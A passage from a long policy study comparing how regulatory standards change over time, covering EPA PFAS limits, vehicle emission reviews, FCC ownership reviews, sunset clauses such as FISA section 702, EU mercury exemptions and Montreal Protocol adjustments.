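The ban on weakening faced a harder test after April 2024, when the EPA set its first limits on PFAS, a family of very durable industrial chemicals. It limited PFOA and PFOS to 4 parts per trillion each and three other PFAS to 10 parts per trillion each, and used a separate formula for mixtures of those three and a sixth chemical (Jones 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). A year later the agency said it would keep the PFOA and PFOS limits but delay compliance from 2029 to 2031, and would drop the rest.

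The EPA has no power to weaken a limit by revising it, so it has argued that it never validly adopted the limits it wants to drop. In September 2025 it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike them down, arguing that its own officials had not followed the Act's public comment procedures. The court refused in January 2026, finding the merits "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. The EPA then asked the judges to set that part of the case aside while it repealed the limits, and they refused again in March. In May the EPA formally proposed the repeal and the delay. The D.C. Circuit heard the underlying case, brought by water utilities and industry, on 18 September. Neither proposal was final on 21 November.

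The proposed repeal would withdraw both the limits and the EPA's original decision that the chemicals needed regulating. The agency tried to withdraw such a decision once before, for the rocket-fuel ingredient perchlorate, but in 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act does not give it that power. That ruling is probably why the EPA now stresses procedural defects, since a decision that was invalid from the start would not need to be withdrawn.

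The delay for PFOA and PFOS raises a different problem because the limits would not change, but people would drink water that exceeds them for up to two more years. The Second Circuit remarked in *Abraham* that moving a standard's effective date could amount to amending the standard, but the court was interpreting a different statute.

### Reviews that can go either way

In 2012 the EPA set greenhouse-gas standards for new cars through the 2025 model year. Carmakers accepted targets so far ahead partly because the EPA promised a mid-term evaluation. Its regulation required it to decide by April 2018 whether the standards for 2022–25 were still appropriate and, if not, to start a rulemaking to make them stricter or looser.

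The Obama administration finished the evaluation more than a year early, confirming the standards in January 2017, a week before it left office. The Trump administration reopened the decision within two months, and in April 2018 it found the same standards too strict, relying on much of the same technical record. States sued, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2019 because the finding had no legal effect until a new rule followed. The new rule, issued in 2020, required emissions to fall by 1.5 per cent a year for the 2021–26 models, compared with about 5 per cent a year under the 2012 standards.

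Like the air conditioner rule of January 2001, the January 2017 decision was an attempt by a departing administration to settle a standard before its successor could object. The air conditioner rule survived because an anti-backsliding clause protected it, but the car standards had no such protection and kept changing. In December 2021 the Biden administration required cuts of roughly 5 to 10 per cent a year for the 2023–26 models, and in February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles altogether.

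A 2019 European Union regulation required average emissions from new cars to fall 37.5 per cent below 2021 levels by 2030. It also required the European Commission to review the rules in 2023. The Commission proposed tighter targets two years early, in July 2021. The resulting law, adopted in 2023, requires a 55 per cent cut by 2030 and a 100 per cent cut from 2035, which in effect ends the sale of new petrol and diesel cars. It also requires another review in 2026.

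This time the review led towards a weaker target. Electric car sales had grown more slowly than carmakers had planned, Chinese competitors were gaining ground, and the German and Italian governments wanted more flexibility. On 16 December 2025 the Commission, again acting early, proposed lowering the 2035 target to 90 per cent. Manufacturers would offset the remaining 10 per cent with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU and for sustainable fuels, so they could still sell some plug-in hybrids and combustion cars. The 100 per cent target remains binding unless the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, both adopt the proposal.

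The Commission used two similar clauses less than five years apart, once to push for tightening the target and once to push for weakening it. It ignored the scheduled date both times, and it can propose new legislation at any time, so the clauses may not have mattered much. Perhaps their main effect was to show carmakers and governments that the target was still negotiable.

### A review that points towards repeal

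Section 202(h) of the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to review, every two years, the limits on how many television stations, radio stations and newspapers one company may own. The FCC had to decide whether the limits were still necessary in the public interest given competition, and repeal or modify any that no longer served that interest. In 2004, Congress changed the interval to four years.

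| Review | What the FCC decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Kept the national television cap at 35 per cent of households and the ban on owning a cable system and a station in one market (2000) | D.C. Circuit sent back the cap and struck down the ban (2002) |
| 2002 | Raised the cap to 45 per cent and relaxed local limits (2003) | Congress set the cap at 39 per cent, and the Third Circuit sent back most of the local changes (2004) |
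| 2006 | Relaxed the ban on owning a newspaper and a station in one market (2007) | Third Circuit struck down the change (2011) |
| 2010 and 2014, combined | Kept most limits (2016), then repealed the newspaper ban and eased others (2017) | Third Circuit struck down the 2017 decision (2019), and the Supreme Court restored it (2021) |
| 2018 | Kept the limits and tightened one on local television (2023) | Eighth Circuit struck down the tightening and part of the existing limit (2025) |

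Section 202(h) did produce deregulation, but slowly. The FCC needed 25 years of reviews and a Supreme Court victory to remove the newspaper ban, which dated from 1975. Litigation delayed the loosening much as it has delayed tightening elsewhere, because the existing rule usually stayed in force while the courts deliberated.

The courts also disagreed about whether section 202(h) allows the FCC to tighten its rules. In 2004 the Third Circuit read "repeal or modify" as leaving the FCC free to make a rule stricter. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit read the same section as a deregulatory command and held that the FCC could not use the review to tighten a rule. That result is the opposite of *Abraham*, where the court stopped an agency from weakening a rule. The appliance statute specifies which way standards may move, while section 202(h) was unclear enough that courts disputed its direction for two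 decades.

### The case against anti-backsliding rules

One objection is that these rules lock in mistakes. DOE sets an appliance standard by forecasting 30 years of sales, energy prices and household habits, and some of those forecasts will be wrong. In 2016 it estimated that the strictest option it was considering for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion units of energy over 30 years. When it repeated the analysis in 2021, the figure was 0.25, about a third lower. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on the House bill, *Don’t Mess With My Home Appliances Act* (2026), found that DOE had repeatedly set standards that failed the statute's tests. AHAM (2026), the trade association for appliance makers, also objects that DOE has to revisit standards because time has passed, even if no worthwhile gains remain.

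The pump figures show that forecasts can be badly off, but not that DOE should have withdrawn the standard, since a smaller saving may still exceed the cost. The statute, however, has no good way to deal with a standard that does turn out to be a mistake. Anyone harmed has 60 days to sue, while a new standard usually takes effect three to five years after publication. The deadline passes long before anyone has bought an appliance built to the new standard, and after that only Congress can loosen it.

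Supporters of the ban tend to overlook that an administration determined to loosen a standard will look for another way to do it, such as refusing to defend the standard in court or declaring that it was never valid. Those methods involve less public evidence and argument than an ordinary revision would.

Critics also worry that an agency that cannot weaken a standard later will set a lower one to begin with. The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence that this happens. DOE made its most cautious decision, to set no standards for nine products, in 1983, four years before the ban on weakening existed. When it reconsidered air conditioners under the ban, it proposed a minimum efficiency rating of 12 in October 2000 and adopted 13 three months later.

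Drinking water gives more support to the worry that regulators hesitate to set limits they can't later weaken. The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act created a process for choosing new contaminants to regulate, but the EPA first finalized a limit through it in 2024, for PFAS. The amendments also required the EPA to weigh costs against benefits, so it is unclear how much of the hesitation came from the ban on weakening.

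An administration about to leave office may have the opposite incentive, because publishing a strict standard in its final weeks binds its successor. The air conditioner rule survived this way, but Congress cancelled three late standards in 2025.

A narrower exception could deal with real mistakes, for example by letting DOE loosen a standard only after sales and energy data showed that it had failed the original tests. The House bill would partly do this by requiring DOE to re-examine each new standard after two years. Under the appliance statute's timetable, though, most standards would not yet apply to any products on sale by then.

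## Laws and exemptions that expire unless renewed

US standards for air quality, appliances and drinking water stay in force if nobody acts. A law, power or exemption with a sunset clause instead ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. Rules get stricter when an exemption expires, because the general rule applies again in full, so delaying renewal helps those who want a stricter rule. Delaying renewal of an obligation helps those who want no rule, since the people it bound are free of it once it expires.

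### What an expiry date changes

Lawmakers have long used expiry clauses. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended this in the Federalist Papers because it would make Congress regularly debate the army and vote on it in public. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) examines how an expiry date affects bargaining over a law. Formally, a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in that it lapses if the legislature does nothing, but this default matters a great deal because passing any law is so hard.

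Gersen concludes that a temporary law is almost certainly cheaper to pass the first time than a permanent one. In Gersen's simplest model, a law gives an interest group a benefit worth *v* each year, and the group values a benefit a year away at a fraction δ of one today. A permanent law is worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* and so on, which adds up to *v*/(1 − δ). A temporary law is worth only the terms for the years it lasts. If δ is 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10*v*, a ten-year law about 6.5*v* and a three-year law 2.7*v*. A group should therefore spend less on lobbying and favours for a temporary law. A group that the law would burden also has less reason to fight it if the burden ends in three years.

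An expiring law is harder to keep in force than a permanent one, because its opponents only have to block a renewal, which is easier than passing a repeal. They can also save their effort for the law's final year.

By setting an expiry date, a legislature also forces a later one to debate and vote on the law. Gersen cites a finding that expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs in 1992. The later legislature still decides whether to tighten the law, loosen it or let it die.

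Gersen recommends temporary laws for newly recognised dangers, since lawmakers know little at first, may overreact to a frightening event, and will have better information when the law comes up for renewal. Kysar (2011) counters that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen concedes that firms may put off costly changes if they expect a temporary rule to lapse, in which case lawmakers learn little from the trial period about how a permanent rule would work.

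### Two obligations that lapsed

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic rifles and other guns, along with new magazines holding more than ten rounds. The ban exempted weapons people already owned and was set to expire after ten years. The House had approved it by 216 votes to 214, so any concession to doubters could have decided the vote.

Ten years later, supporters could not get the ban renewed. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it for another decade, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun makers' allies then opposed their own bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. A House bill to make the ban permanent did not pass, and the ban ended that September. Gersen cites a news report that attributed the failure to lobbying by the National Rifle Association and to election-year politics. If the ban had been permanent,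 its opponents would have had to get a repeal through a Senate that had just voted to keep it.

The chemical-facility security programme lapsed with far less opposition. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security a three-year power to make high-risk chemical plants adopt security plans against terrorism. Congress then renewed the programme repeatedly, often in spending bills and for a year or less at a time. A fuller renewal in 2014 tightened the programme by protecting whistleblowers but loosened it by giving lower-risk sites a quicker route to approval.

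In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, and the chemical industry's main trade association also supported renewal. Senate leaders tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent just before the summer recess, but one senator, Rand Paul, objected. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July. Federal law no longer required about 3,200 sites to follow their security plans, and the department lost its power to inspect them or to check their staff against the terrorist watchlist. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme.

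Renewing an expiring obligation takes time on a crowded legislative calendar as well as a majority, so anyone who can use up that time can end the rule. This risk remained even after seventeen years of renewals had made the next one look like a formality.

### Surveillance under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. A special court approved the programme's procedures for up to a year at a time, so the agencies did not need a separate order for each target. The agencies also collected the targets' messages with Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant.

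Section 702 is a power, but its expiry works like the expiry of an exemption, because without it the government generally has to show a judge probable cause for each target under the older part of the Act. Delay in renewing it therefore helps lawmakers who want tighter limits on the agencies, and the government needs their votes to keep the programme.

Congress passed section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at every renewal. Changes to the law have also usually come at renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The table shows the main changes at each long renewal.

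| Renewal | Limits tightened | Powers widened | New expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | None | None | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | Procedures and records for searches about Americans; a court order before the FBI reads the results in some criminal cases | Emergency surveillance of Americans abroad without a separate order, under a neighbouring section | End of 2023 |
| April 2024 | Prior approval and written reasons for FBI searches about Americans; no searches solely for evidence of crime, with exceptions | Drug trafficking added as a purpose; more companies covered; vetting of foreign travellers | April 2026 |

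Congress renewed the law without changes in 2012, according to the 2018 news report *Congress Approves Six-Year Extension of Surveillance Law*. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked details of the surveillance programmes, and members of both parties began pressing for limits. The expiry date alone had not tightened the law, but it gave critics an opportunity to bargain for changes once they had the leaks and support from both parties.

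In December 2017 Congress had not agreed on terms, so it extended the deadline by a few weeks, according to FPRI (2018), a foreign policy institute. The Senate passed the renewal by 65 votes to 34 on 18 January, a day before the extension ran out. According to Kohse's *Summary* (2018), the court-order requirement covered only criminal investigations unrelated to national security, and only searches that the FBI had not designed to find foreign intelligence.

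The National Security Agency used to collect messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from one, a practice called "abouts" collection. It stopped in April 2017 because of compliance problems. The rules then got stricter in two steps. The 2018 law required the government to give Congress 30 days' notice before restarting the practice, except in an emergency, and the 2024 law banned it.

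The 2024 renewal tightened the law by requiring FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for information about an American, unless a life was at risk. Searches concerning a politician or a news organisation needed approval from the deputy director. The renewal also widened the law by requiring more companies to help. The law had covered phone, email and cloud providers, and Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities. An amendment that would have required a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

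FBI searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. The 2024 law can't account for the whole drop, because it codified approval procedures that the FBI already had, but it did make those procedures harder to abandon.

About half of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006 and added privacy protections to address fears about some of the provisions, as the blog post *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* points out.

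### The missed deadline of 2026

Short extensions kept section 702 in force past April 2026, until 12 June. In late April the House passed a three-year renewal, but it stalled in the Senate. A procedural vote there failed on 5 June when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, as CBS News reported in *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed. The section expired for the first time the next day, as DiMolfetta had warned in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026).

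The law lapsed partly because a group of Republicans had blocked renewals that lacked a warrant requirement. Democratic support had also collapsed, mainly because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that days after the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. A required renewal vote lets politicians bargain over any grievance, including those unrelated to the law.

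The surveillance continued because the 2008 law has a transition clause that keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a further year in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies could still refuse to cooperate and test the clause in court, but in 2008 the same court held that similar wording kept orders to companies in force after a predecessor law expired (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

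The clause also removed most of the pressure the expiry date put on Congress to act, because nothing would stop until nine months after that date. Before the deadline, the Speaker of the House had warned that roughly 65 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the programme, but by mid-July, Roll Call reported, lawmakers were in no apparent hurry to restore it.

In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees pushed for renewal before the new Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal. Critics may still get the warrant requirement they want, but they may lose their leverage if leaders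 put an unamended renewal into a bill that Congress has to pass.

### Mercury in lamps

The European Union's RoHS rules on hazardous substances in electronics have applied since July 2006. They ban lead, mercury and several other substances from electrical equipment above trace amounts, but exempt uses for which manufacturers do not yet have a substitute. Compact fluorescent lamps, for example, need mercury to work, so the original directive, adopted in January 2003, allowed up to 5 milligrams in each lamp.

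That directive required the European Commission to review each exemption at least every four years, but it set no general expiry date. After a review, the Commission tightened this exemption in 2010, cutting the allowance for general-purpose compact lamps under 30 watts to 3.5 milligrams from 2012 and 2.5 milligrams from 2013.

A new directive in 2011 made exemptions temporary. They last up to five years for most equipment, and a manufacturer that wants more time must apply at least 18 months before the exemption expires. It must show that a substitute is impracticable or unreliable, or would do more harm overall than the substance it replaces. Firms that want to keep using mercury therefore have to justify this with evidence, whereas OSHA has to prove its case for every workplace limit it wants to lower.

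The compact-lamp exemption was due to end on 21 July 2016. The lighting industry's association applied for renewal in January 2015, and under the 2011 directive an exemption stays valid until the Commission decides on a pending application. The Commission was supposed to decide six months before the expiry date, but it ordered studies, consulted, and took until December 2021. By then LED lamps, which contain no mercury, had become cheap and widely available, and the Commission declined to renew the exemption for general lighting. The directive guarantees firms at least 12 months to adjust after a refusal. The exemption ended on 24 February 2023, six years and seven months late, and the one for common fluorescent tubes ended that August. Some special-purpose lamps, such as those that produce ultraviolet light, received further renewals.

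Manufacturers could therefore keep mercury lamps on sale for years by filing an application, whatever its merits. They had no reason to hurry the Commission, and environmental groups could only complain about the delay.

The expiry also had less effect than the dates suggest, because separate energy-efficiency rules had already ended sales of most screw-in compact lamps in September 2021 and were due to remove the most common type of tube a week after its mercury exemption ended. The refusal to renew mattered mainly for plug-in compact lamps and thinner tubes, which the efficiency rules had left on the market. Cheap LEDs made both sets of rules easier to adopt. Even so, the Commission could end the exemption without asking the European Parliament and the national governments to pass a new law.

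### Sunset dates for chemicals

REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, uses expiry dates more broadly. When the Commission adds a dangerous substance to its authorisation list, it sets a "sunset date", after which nobody may use the substance without permission. Each addition widens the scope of the rules, and each permission has its own review date. The burden is again on users, who have to apply for permission.

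REACH also lets companies keep using a substance after its sunset date while an application for permission is pending. Chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in chrome plating, had a sunset date in September 2017, but a group of suppliers had applied in time on behalf of many users. The Commission granted permission in December 2020. The European Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision because the Commission had not properly established the risks. The court left the permission in place for up to a year to avoid an abrupt stop. Plating firms thus continued for more than five years after the sunset date, first under a pending application and then under a permission that the court found unlawful.

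### How often renewal was automatic

When Gersen wrote, nobody had comprehensively counted how often such laws are renewed, and his examples include both renewals and expirations. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers and eventually made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. From 1976 onwards, about half the US states adopted laws that periodically terminate agencies or regulations unless they are renewed. The judge and scholar Guido Calabresi found that these laws had abolished only trivial rules, which would probably have been abolished anyway.

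Of section 702's three long renewals, only the one in 2012 was automatic, in the sense that Congress changed nothing. Most of the chemical-security renewals were routine extensions, but the last attempt at renewal failed. In the EU cases, only the continuation while an application was pending was automatic, and it required little more than paperwork from the user.

The expiry dates that tightened rules were those on permissions, namely the surveillance power in 2018 and 2024 and the mercury exemption in 2023. In both cases, the party that needed a renewal had to offer or prove something to get it. The gun ban ended without renewal, and the chemical-security programme ended after one mixed revision. Even an expiring permission puts little pressure on its holder if it continues while a decision is pending, unless the law sets a binding deadline for that decision.

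## Tightening by vote without ratification: the Montreal Protocol

A treaty is usually harder to tighten than a domestic law, because each state has to ratify the change. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can skip ratification for chemicals already under control by adopting an adjustment, which binds even the parties that opposed it. They have adopted adjustments at seven meetings since 1990. At the first six they mainly tightened the controls, and at the most recent, in 2018, they loosened one control.

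### How the parties adjust a control

The process starts with an assessment of the controls. Article 6 requires the parties to carry one out at least every four years, beginning in 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels then have a year to report.

Article 2(9) allows the parties to act on the assessment in four steps.

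1. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. At the meeting, the parties make "every effort" to reach consensus.
3. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest.
4. The UN Secretary-General notifies all parties of the decision, which comes into force six months later unless the parties chose another date.

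The original 1987 text, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could together block a proposal. *The London Amendment (1990)*, published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat (1990), replaced that test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. If 90 developing countries and 40 others vote, a proposal needs 87 votes, including at least 46 from the first group and 21 from the second, so neither group can impose a cut on the other.

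The parties must carry out the assessment but do not have to make an adjustment, and the existing schedule continues if they decide nothing. Article 2(9) refers to "further adjustments and reductions" and contains no anti-backsliding rule, so the parties can also use it to weaken a control.

The parties seem never to have voted on an adjustment. They adopted the first set by consensus in London, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), and no vote on a later one is known. The possibility of a vote may still discourage a small group from holding out, but nobody can observe that directly.

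Many developed countries went to London wanting to end CFC use by 1997, but the need for consensus led to a deadline of 2000. Thirteen governments then signed a declaration that they would stop by 1997, and the European Commission said it had accepted the agreed schedule reluctantly. One group of observers calculated that the UN Environment Programme's proposals would allow 5.5 million tonnes of CFCs before production ended, compared with about 2 million under the European Community's proposals.

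### The CFC schedule in numbers

The table shows the yearly allowance under each version of the schedule for a hypothetical developed country that consumed 100 units of the main CFCs in 1986. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a unit is not the same as a tonne.

| Year | As agreed in 1987 | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100 until June, then a yearly rate of 80 | 100 | 100 |
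| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80 until June, then a yearly rate of 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Under the 1987 schedule, the country could have consumed 675 units in the ten years from 1993 to 2002. The London adjustments reduced that to 345 units and the Copenhagen adjustments to 150, 78 per cent below the original total. These totals exclude amounts the parties allowed for uses they judged essential.

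The London schedule was looser than the original for a time. The new text, in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), dropped the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993 and kept the freeze at 1986 levels until the end of 1994. The difference lasted only six months, because the Copenhagen schedule required a 75 per cent cut from January 1994. That schedule became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, ten months after the Copenhagen meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

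### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists every round of adjustments, and the table gives the main changes in each. HCFCs are chemicals that firms adopted to replace CFCs because HCFCs do less damage to ozone. Halons are gases used in fire extinguishers.

| Meeting | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End of CFCs and halons by 2000 | Tighter |
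| Copenhagen, 1992 | End of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996, and of halons by 1994 | Tighter |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs; end of the pesticide methyl bromide by 2010 in developed countries | Tighter |
| Montreal, 1997 | End of methyl bromide by 2005 in developed countries and 2015 in developing ones | Tighter |
| Beijing, 1999 | Cuts in what developed countries may produce to supply developing ones | Tighter |
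| Montreal, 2007 | Earlier end of HCFCs, mainly in developing countries | Tighter |
| Quito, 2018 | New exceptions to the end of HCFCs | Looser |

Some of these changes were small, such as the one to the HCFC cap, which equals a country's HCFC consumption in 1989 plus a percentage of its CFC consumption that year. The parties set the percentage at 3.1 in Copenhagen, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1992), and lowered it to 2.8 three years later (Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

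In the Beijing round, the parties closed a larger gap. Developed countries had stopped consuming CFCs in 1996 but could still make limited amounts for developing countries, which had more time to comply. The parties agreed to cut that production in steps from 2003 and end it in 2010, as the Protocol's current text shows.

The 2007 round tightened the rules most for developing countries. Until then, they only had to freeze their HCFC consumption from 2016 and end it in 2040. *Decision XIX/6* (2007) required them to freeze it in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010, cut it by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025, and end it in 2030. A small allowance for servicing old refrigerators and air conditioners, averaging 2.5 per cent a year, lasts until 2040. Developed countries had to cut consumption by 75 per cent by 2010, instead of the 65 per cent previously required,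 and end consumption in 2020, with a servicing allowance of 0.5 per cent a year until 2030.

The 2007 round, twenty years after the treaty, is the most persuasive sign that the procedure kept working after the initial alarm had faded. But the motive had partly changed by then. HCFCs also warm the climate, and under the decision the parties were to favour substitutes that do less climate damage. They could act on this new reason to tighten through the procedure they already had.

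In 2018 the parties used the same procedure to loosen the HCFC rules. The 0.5 per cent allowance had covered only refrigeration and air conditioning. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* extended it to existing fire-protection equipment, medical sprays for burns, and solvents for making rocket engines. The parties also empowered themselves to permit further production, with no fixed cap, for uses they agree are essential.

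This change was modest, and the parties had planned for it. The 2007 decision had scheduled reviews of these allowances, and the expert panel had reported a continuing need for HCFCs in fire equipment, laboratories and a few niche uses, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*. But it did loosen the rules, and the parties could try a larger loosening the same way. They would need the agreement of countries that have already closed their factories and paid for substitutes, which is probably a better safeguard than anything in Article 2(9).

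### New substances and the Kigali Amendment

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment rather than an adjustment. Each state must ratify the amendment, and later adjustments to the controls on that chemical bind only the states that have done so. For instance, when the parties moved the phase-out date for carbon tetrachloride to 1996, the new date applied only to those that had ratified the London Amendment.

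The 1987 text was less clear about how chemicals could be added. One sentence provided that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it, while another pointed to the ordinary amendment procedure in the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention. The London Amendment deleted the sentence about the two-thirds vote, which removed a possible way to widen the treaty's scope by vote. The parties adopted the amendment at the same meeting where they first used their power to tighten the treaty's controls.

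At the London meeting, the parties used both procedures on the same day, adopting a set of adjustments and an amendment on 29 June 1990. The adjustments came into force for every party on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. The amendment came into force on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting, and had 65 ratifications by the end of July 1993. The 1997 meeting also produced both adjustments and an amendment. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) gave the adjustments a start date six months away, but the amendment needed at least 20 ratifications and could not come into force before 1999.

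Persuading the last states to ratify took far longer. A list from the Ozone Secretariat shows that the parties adopted a decision about ratification at nearly every annual meeting from 1991 to 2025. The parties did not all ratify the first four amendments until the mid-2010s, some fifteen years after adopting the fourth.

The fifth is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). It shows the limits of adjustment, because the parties could not adjust a schedule for gases the treaty didn't cover. HFCs became a problem largely through the treaty's earlier success. Firms used them to replace CFCs and HCFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

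Negotiating the amendment took seven years and ended with an all-night session, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Most developed countries had to start cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent reduction by 2036. Most developing countries began with a freeze in 2024 and must reach 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group faces controls from 2028 and must reach 85 per cent by 2047.

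Ratification accounted for only part of that delay. The amendment had the 20 ratifications it needed more than a year before it came into force on 1 January 2019. Seven years of talks had preceded ratification, and an adjustment procedure would not necessarily have shortened them, since the parties would still have had to agree on who should cut and who should pay.

Because the amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, it covers fewer countries than the treaty. The United States joined only in 2022, and by October 2026 the amendment bound 175 of the treaty's 198 parties. Even so, nearly all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

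Because the treaty now lists HFCs, the parties to the Kigali Amendment can speed up the cuts by adjustment. They have not yet done so. In 2025 they asked for information on faster scenarios as part of a study of future funding, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

### Why the parties kept tightening

Alarming science is the most obvious rival explanation for the early rounds. Researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. At the London meeting, the head of the World Meteorological Organization told delegates that an assessment had confirmed CFCs as the cause and found measurable ozone losses over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. The head of the UN Environment Programme said it was now accepted that halving CFC output would not save the ozone layer. Reports of faster ozone loss also spurred the Copenhagen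 decisions, according to the India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*.

Substitutes were becoming available at the same time. In 1987 industry had no ready replacement for many uses of CFCs and expected any replacement to be expensive. By 1990 many developed countries told the London meeting that their national programmes were well ahead of the treaty's dates, so the adjustment partly formalised what they were already doing. But some delegates said that firm deadlines had pushed industry to look for substitutes, so the falling cost of replacement was partly an effect of the treaty.

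CFC producers had commercial reasons to accept tighter controls. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in March 1988 that it would stop. A company that has invested in a substitute gains if its rivals can no longer sell the cheaper original, which helps explain why industry resistance weakened so quickly. The same incentive may explain why a rule without exceptions suited these companies, since a country that could opt out might have become a base for cheap CFC exports.

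The treaty's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. The London Amendment also treats a state that has joined the treaty but not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. A state unhappy with an adjustment can withdraw from the treaty, but it would lose access to most of the market. This deterrent is weaker for HFCs, because the Kigali Amendment's trade ban does not start until 2033.

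Money mattered most to developing countries. In 1990 the treaty had about 60 parties, which accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption, but China and India were not among them. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching to other chemicals and equipment. After the meeting adopted the package, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend that their governments sign and ratify, respectively. Both countries joined within two years.

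The fund also affects how strictly adjustments bind developing countries. Under the London Amendment, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The other parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. Similarly, in the 2007 decision, the parties accepted faster HCFC cuts on the understanding that funding would be "stable and sufficient".

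These explanations account well for why the parties wanted stricter controls, but not for why one set of controls bound every party within nine months while another, from the same meeting, took over two years to start. The science and the delegates were the same for both, so the difference in speed and coverage comes mainly from the procedure.

The procedure's effect on the final outcome is harder to establish. Every party eventually ratified the first four amendments, so most would probably have ratified stricter CFC cuts too. If so, the adjustment procedure brought the cuts into force years sooner and removed the advantage of withholding ratification. The earlier dates mattered because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

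### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

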